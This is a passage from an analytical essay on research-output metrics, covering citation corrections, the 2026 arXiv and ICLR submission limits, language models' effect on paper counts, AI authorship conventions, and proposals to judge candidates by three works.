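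The ratio's sign is also unreliable. In 2024, ACL published fewer papers than the year before and received more citations. Under the study's own rules, ACL's elasticity should be positive, but the study reports −1.2 and treats this as a mismatch between size and impact.

A field's popularity is harder to correct for. Hoepner and colleagues suggest that it can raise a paper's citations regardless of the paper's quality. When they separated ICLR 2023 papers by field, the correlation between scores and citations became stronger in some fields and disappeared in others. Comparing papers on the same topic removes the advantage of working on a popular one, but it can penalise the papers that made the topic popular. BERT's citations, for example, would look less impressive beside those of the many models based on it.

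Looking at how later papers use a citation can help. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* found that papers with more influence than their citation counts suggested received a larger share of their citations in results sections, where researchers usually compare their work with earlier methods. Semantic Scholar's count of "influential citations" is also meant to identify the papers that later work depends on. *APRES* (2026) used this count for 26,707 recent submissions to ICLR and NeurIPS. The average was only 2.07 per paper, which is too low for the count to separate most of these papers from one another.

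Self-citation is simpler to correct for, by excluding citations from papers that share an author with the cited work. Su and colleagues did this and still found that authors' favourite papers had more citations. The correction depends on accurate author profiles, because lumping can make a namesake's citation look like a self-citation, and splitting can hide a real one. It also leaves in citations from close colleagues who were not co-authors.

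Finally, people can use research without citing it. Programmers download code, companies build methods into products, and researchers stop citing techniques that everyone knows. Su and colleagues counted stars on GitHub, where people share code and can star projects they like. Accepted papers that authors ranked highest averaged 755 stars, compared with 347 for those they ranked lowest. But only 678 of 2,530 submissions had a star count, and a star may reflect only passing interest. *Internal and External Impacts of Natural Language Processing Papers* (2025) looked for mentions in policy documents and the media, and found 18,586 links from media coverage to papers at ACL, EMNLP and NAACL. If a company uses a method in its products without disclosing it, that use may not appear in any of these records.

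## The rise in submissions in 2026: arXiv and ICLR

On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting how many papers one person can submit each month. ICLR had introduced its own limits a few weeks earlier, for papers due that September. Both were responding to a surge in submissions, many of them written with AI. These limits affect what later paper counts will measure.

### arXiv's limit of two submissions a month

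arXiv's monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They almost doubled again in the next two years, reaching 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, the post that announced the limit. Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, gives a figure of 17,271 for November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The monthly total has therefore grown more in the four years since then than in arXiv's first 31 years.

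AI papers grew fastest. Avasthi (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category, one of the six that CSET treats as AI, rose more than sixfold in two years. Gault (2026) almost certainly makes a mistake in giving a sixfold increase for all of computer science. arXiv's total rose by 19,794, so unless other subjects shrank, a sixfold increase would mean that computer science had fewer than 4,000 submissions in September 2024, when it had far more.

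Under the new rule, a person can submit up to two papers per calendar month across all subjects and have at most three under consideration at once. Rejected submissions count towards the limit, as theHigherGeometer (2026) points out on Mastodon, but papers that a co-author submits do not.

The rule is meant to save moderators' time. About 300 volunteers check that submissions meet arXiv's minimum standards. September's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a small proportion of authors were sending large numbers of poor papers, which could delay other people's work by days or weeks. Moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more "salami papers", which divide one study into several articles. arXiv calls the limit a stopgap while it improves its procedures.

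### Effects on counts by author and by month

The limit applies to the person who submits a paper, so it does not cap how many papers a person's name can appear on. Five people who work together can submit ten papers a month and put all five names on each. Whole counting then credits each of them with 120 papers a year. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the limit by having different co-authors submit.

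Fractional counting is harder to inflate this way. If everyone who submits a paper is also one of its authors, the number of papers in a month cannot exceed twice the number of authors, so average fractional output cannot exceed two papers per author. The five colleagues have two papers each by this measure.

People who write alone can post at most 24 papers a year. Someone who finishes four papers a month can post only two of them, or add a colleague as an author to submit the other two. Adding the colleague increases the number of authors per paper, even if the colleague only submitted it. arXiv's page for each paper names the submitter, so an analyst could check whether prolific authors have started having coauthors submit some of their papers. The submitter's name is a poor measure of who did the research, though, because a student may submit papers for a whole group.

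The limit also makes submission dates a less accurate record of when research was finished. Someone who finishes five papers in October, none in November and one in December can post two each month, and their output will look steady. Annual totals are less affected, except when authors hold papers finished late in the year until January.

One month of data suggests that the limit has done little to reduce total submissions. arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 2.8% a month over the previous two years. If 300 people had each been sending five papers a month, limiting them to two would remove 900 submissions, or about 2% of September's total. Ordinary growth would replace those in under a month.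 The limit could still help moderators if those 900 papers took much more of their time than other papers did.

Earlier restrictions also complicate comparisons over time. In late 2025, arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review. In January 2026, it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author. Previously, an academic email address had been enough. In May, it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work. A study of arXiv papers from 2024 to 2027 would cover five sets of rules, and a fall in review articles or first-time authors could be due to the rules alone.

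Avasthi objects that arXiv now lets its moderators' time determine how much science enters the record. Avasthi argues that a researcher with AI tools or an automated laboratory may get from a question to a result in days, and that people still choose the questions and judge the answers. Cutts replies in effect that publication is not the same as progress, and that slowing publication might do some good. Avasthi's objection is strongest for a productive person working alone, who has to wait while a large group posts as much as before. But an author who had been splitting each study into three papers can now post it as one and lose only the higher count.

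### How many papers ICLR 2027 received

ICLR has grown even faster than arXiv. In its retrospective on the 2026 conference, ICLR (2026) reports 19,525 valid submissions. The ICLR fact sheet gives 11,603 for the year before.

The submission totals for ICLR 2027 come from social media. Hiemstra (2026) put the number at 60,000 and attached a screenshot of a post by Denny Zhou, who wrote that the conference had received more submissions than in all previous years combined. The description of the screenshot also lists 55,972 submissions for 2026, which cannot be right.

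The figure of 55,972 is probably the total for all ICLR conferences before 2027. Huang's study of ICLR reviews covered 36,113 submissions from 2017 to 2025, and adding the 19,525 from 2026 makes 55,638. That leaves 334 for the first four conferences, which is plausible because the first had only 67. If so, ICLR 2027 received more than 55,972 submissions, and 60,000 is the better estimate. That is about three times the 2026 total, and more than arXiv received in all subjects in its busiest month. An official total could be lower if, like the 2026 figure, it leaves out submissions that were invalid or in the wrong format.

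Between 2025 and 2026, ICLR's submissions rose by 68%, but its number of reviewers rose by only 18%. For 2026, 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews, an average of 4.2 each. That was about four reviews for every paper that ICLR did not reject before review. At the same rates, 60,000 papers would need about 57,000 reviewers.

### ICLR's two limits and the evidence for them

The ICLR guidelines for 2027 limit each author to 20 submissions, of which at most one can have no qualified reviewer among its authors. A person qualifies as a reviewer if they have published at one of 25 listed conferences and journals. If authors exceed either limit, ICLR rejects papers at random until everyone is within it.

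The ICLR chairs say the limit of 20 papers affects very few people, since fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than that to the 2026 conference. Many of those authors had acceptance rates well below average, and none had more than 20 papers accepted. The chairs doubt that anyone can contribute meaningfully to 20 papers, but they worry that a lower limit would hurt junior researchers, who can't always control which papers the head of their lab joins.

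Such a high limit will not change the list of prolific authors much. At the 2026 acceptance rate of 27%, someone with 20 submissions has about a two-in-three chance of getting at least five accepted, which is enough to be prolific by Azad and Banu's definition. IJCAI's limit of eight submissions makes five acceptances much less likely.

The limit on newcomers could affect many more papers. The chairs say that about 20% of submissions in 2026 had no author on the programme committee. A quarter of these were rejected without review, and the rest were accepted at about half the rate of papers with a committee member among their authors. These percentages imply the following numbers:

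| ICLR 2026 submissions with no author on the committee | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Submitted | 3,900 |
| Rejected without review | 980 |
| Reviewed | 2,900 |
| Accepted | 460 |

The last row is based on an assumed acceptance rate of 31% for papers with a committee member, the rate needed to reach ICLR's total of 5,355 accepted papers. At that rate, papers without one made up about 9% of those accepted. The chairs acknowledge that many of these papers were excellent.

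The second row is inconsistent with ICLR's retrospective, which reports only 779 papers rejected without review in the whole conference. The chairs may have included submissions that ICLR had removed and left out of its count of 19,525, or their percentages may be very rough.

An experienced researcher who did not review for ICLR 2026 would be missing from the committee list but would still qualify under the 2027 rule, so the share of papers with no qualified author was probably below 20%.

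One would expect a low acceptance rate from beginners even without AI. The case for the limit would be stronger with evidence that these papers had become more common or worse since AI tools improved. The chairs say that other conferences have seen a rapid rise, especially in the past year, but that most have not published their data.

Even if the limit works as intended, it can offset only a small part of ICLR's growth. About 40% of the papers without a committee member had an author who submitted more than one such paper. These made up 8% of all submissions in 2026, or about 1,600 papers, and some would still have been allowed because each author may keep one. ICLR's total then rose by around 40,000 in a year. The limit would matter more if newcomers with several papers caused much of that rise, as the chairs expected.

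### Objections to the ICLR limits

The chairs admit that the new rules will restrict some good researchers, including people who have published a great deal outside the listed venues. KDD, the data mining conference that CSRankings leaves out by default, is not on ICLR's list either, so someone with ten KDD papers and none elsewhere counts as a newcomer. The rules will also restrict junior researchers who have several good papers to resubmit because earlier reviewers treated them badly. The chairs think the strain on reviewers would harm most authors more than the limits do.

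The chairs also acknowledge that the rule for newcomers encourages gift authorship. A newcomer with three papers can submit only one, but can submit all three by adding a qualified researcher to each. One researcher could lend their name to 20 papers. Like anyone with three or more submissions, they would have to review at least six papers, but that is far less work than contributing to 20. The chairs say they are watching for gift authorship, ask people to report it, and trust senior researchers to refuse.

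The rule also gives newcomers a reason to remove names. If four of them write four papers together and all sign each one, they can submit only one. If each signs a different paper, they can submit all four. Here is how the same work might appear in the records:

| What the four newcomers do | Papers | Authors per paper | Average papers per newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, all sign every paper | 4 | 4 | 4 |
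| Submit one paper together | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Each sign one paper | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Add a qualified author to every paper | 4 | 5 | 4 |

An analyst who compares ICLR 2026 with ICLR 2027 could therefore find differences in team size that don't reflect any change in how people work.

Gift authorship may be detectable. ICLR publishes the author names on every submission after review ends, including rejected papers, so it is possible to check whether established researchers began to appear on papers by groups of newcomers in 2027. A person whose co-authors form many unconnected groups would stand out, but DBLP uses the same pattern to find profiles that mix up two people. The evidence would also only suggest gift authorship, because a newcomer who feared breaking the rule might have found a supervisor who really helped.

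Hiemstra proposes a more radical change, in which conferences would invite their speakers and leave all the papers online. That would end the conference's reviewing problem, but it would also make talks useless as a measure of output, because the number of speakers would depend on the organisers' plans and not on how much research people had done.

### Output after authors adopt language models

Some of the growth in submissions comes from people writing more papers each. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (*Science*, December 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues estimated how much language models contribute to this. They used 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024, from arXiv, the biology server bioRxiv and the social science server SSRN.

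The researchers had no direct record of who used a language model, so they inferred it from the text. They compared abstracts from before 2023, presumably written by people, with abstracts generated by a language model, and used the differences in wording to detect later papers that a model had probably helped to write. They took the date of an author's first such paper as the date the author started using a model. They then compared the author's output before and after that date with that of similar authors who had no such papers.

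Adopters went on to post about a third more papers on arXiv and over 50% more on bioRxiv and SSRN. The estimates ranged from 24% to 89%, depending on the field and the author's background. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions had some of the largest increases, at 43% to 89%, while those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries had smaller increases. This makes sense if the models save the most time for people who would otherwise struggle to write in English.

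The difference could also distort comparisons between countries. Suppose two countries publish the same number of papers, and language models then raise output by 60% in one and 25% in the other. The first country's share of their combined papers rises from 50% to 56%, even though the number of researchers hasn't changed.

The study provides good evidence that adopters publish more, but the size of the effect is less certain. The study can identify authors as adopters only when they post a paper, so it is more likely to classify them as adopters during a period when they are unusually productive for another reason. This would exaggerate the effect of the models. The study could also underestimate the effect, because people who used AI for their code and analysis but wrote the text themselves would be in the comparison group.

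The data also end in June 2024, before AI agents could carry out much of a research project, so the effect may be considerably larger now. An increase of a third would not account for the near-doubling of arXiv submissions since September 2024, even if every author had started using a language model after that date.

The same study found that polished writing had stopped being a sign of good research. Among papers apparently written without a model, more complex language went with a higher chance of passing peer review and being published, but among papers that a model had probably helped to write, it went with a lower chance of publication.

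Good writing used to help moderators and reviewers sort papers quickly, because it took time and skill, and people who wrote well were often careful in other ways. Now that anyone can produce complex prose with almost no effort, moderators and reviewers can infer little from it about the person who submitted it, and they have lost this shortcut just as the number of papers has risen. The ICLR chairs complain of "paper-shaped objects" from people who cannot check the claims in them.

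AI-written papers can also introduce errors into citation data. ICLR found that many submissions to its 2026 conference cited works that did not exist or got the details of cited works badly wrong. It used software to flag suspicious references, had at least three people check each flagged paper, and rejected those with confirmed cases. An index that collects preprints without such checks could create records for nonexistent papers or add undeserved citations to real ones.

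### Why good papers can still mislead about effort

Removing bad papers would not make the rest a reliable measure of human effort. A paper count is roughly

papers = hours of human work / hours per paper

Counting papers is a way to compare hours of work if each paper takes a similar number of hours. Until recently, a serious paper took at least a certain amount of time in practice, but the hours per paper still varied widely between fields, so Luo tried to convert between fields with ICLR points. AI tools now make the hours per paper vary between people in the same field and from year to year.

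Suppose two researchers each work 1,600 hours a year and produce equally good papers. One needs 400 hours for each paper and writes four. The other uses AI for most of the experiments and writing, needs 100 hours for each paper, and writes 16. If the input is human time, the second researcher is four times as productive for the same effort. Selecting papers by peer review or citations would not remove this difference, because all 20 are good.

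The problem is similar for topics. If a hundred people work on each of two topics and each person publishes one paper a year, each topic has half the papers. Suppose AI then triples output on the first topic, where all experiments run on a computer, but not on the second, which depends on interviews. The first topic's share rises to 75%, though nobody has changed what they work on. An analyst could wrongly conclude that researchers had lost interest in the second.

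Computing may also have replaced some of the human time, but author lists don't include it. If the input includes the cost of running the models, a researcher who produces four times as many papers may not be four times as productive.

In an extreme example from November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a deterministic algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, a goal researchers had pursued for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the authors' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The authors verified, simplified and clarified the result.

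A bibliographic index would record this as one paper by three people. Whole counting would give each of them one paper and fractional counting a third of one, the same as if they had spent years finding the algorithm themselves. Citations may correctly show that the paper is important, but anyone who used citations to judge the three authors would credit them with ideas they say were not theirs.

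Their own contribution still mattered, because other researchers can use a proof more easily once somebody has checked and simplified it. But that is different work from inventing the algorithm, and the paper would list the same names whichever they had done.

### Companies and models as authors

The three authors followed the usual practice of naming only people. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (*Quanta Magazine*, November 2026) reports that thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. AI companies do otherwise, with OpenAI signing papers in the company's name and Anthropic listing its model Claude as the author.

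These choices alter the count even when the work is the same. Suppose three people ask a model to solve a problem and then check its proof. With fractional counting, the credit depends on whose names they print:

| Authors on the paper | Credit for each person | Credit for the company or model |
|---|---|---|
| The three people | 1/3 | 0 |
| The three people and the model | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The company or model alone | 0 | 1 |

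If mathematicians list only people as authors while companies list only themselves or their models, a headcount of authors will include the mathematicians who checked AI-generated proofs but omit the company staff who did the same. It will also make it look as if almost nobody works on industry research.

Indexes will need a rule for the new names. A profile for OpenAI would combine the work of everyone at the company, so its paper count could not be compared with an individual's. Claude raises additional problems because it is both a human name and the name of a series of Anthropic models. An index could reasonably give each version its own profile or put them all in one, but the choice could greatly change a list of the most prolific authors. For a study of researchers, the simplest solution is to remove companies and models from the headcount, keep their papers in the total, and report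 how many there are.

Statements about how authors used AI would be more informative than author lists. *Quanta* reports that by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed a contribution from AI. ICLR requires such a statement for 2027, and arXiv tells authors to disclose their use of AI tools. An analyst could use these statements to make a separate count of papers in which AI supplied the main ideas.

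Disclosure alone is too broad a category for this, because it can cover anything from correcting grammar to proving the theorem. People who used AI most heavily may also have the strongest reason to be vague. Disclosure statements would be easier to analyse if authors chose from a fixed list of tasks, as they do when reporting their own contributions under the CRediT scheme.

### Judging three works instead of counting them

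Some computer scientists want the number of papers to matter less in hiring. Lance Fortnow (November 2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, reports that a group of theory faculty urge hiring committees to consider at most three works that a candidate has produced since July 2026, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

Limiting each candidate to three papers would remove much of the reward for splitting a study into several papers or publishing weak ones. A candidate with 16 recent papers and one with four would both have to choose three, and the committee would have time to read them.

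Writing more papers would still help a little, because the best papers from a larger set are likely to be better. If each paper has a 10% chance of being outstanding, someone with four papers has a 34% chance of having at least one outstanding paper, and someone with 16 has an 81% chance. The test of understanding is therefore at least as important as the limit, since generating more papers doesn't prepare a candidate for detailed questions about any one of them.

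The test also rewards something a committee can observe. The committee can ask why a proof needs a certain assumption, what would happen without it, and which problem the candidate would try next, but it cannot easily find out whether the candidate or a model had the original idea. Candidates who had the idea themselves should do well, and so should those who got it from a model and then studied it closely.

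The proposal has drawbacks. Placing no limit on work from before July 2026 favours candidates who had already published a lot by then over those who were just starting. Testing understanding also takes much longer than counting the papers on a CV, so departments with hundreds of applicants may still use paper counts to decide whom to interview. Candidates would then have the same incentive to publish as many papers as they can, at least until they reached the shortlist.
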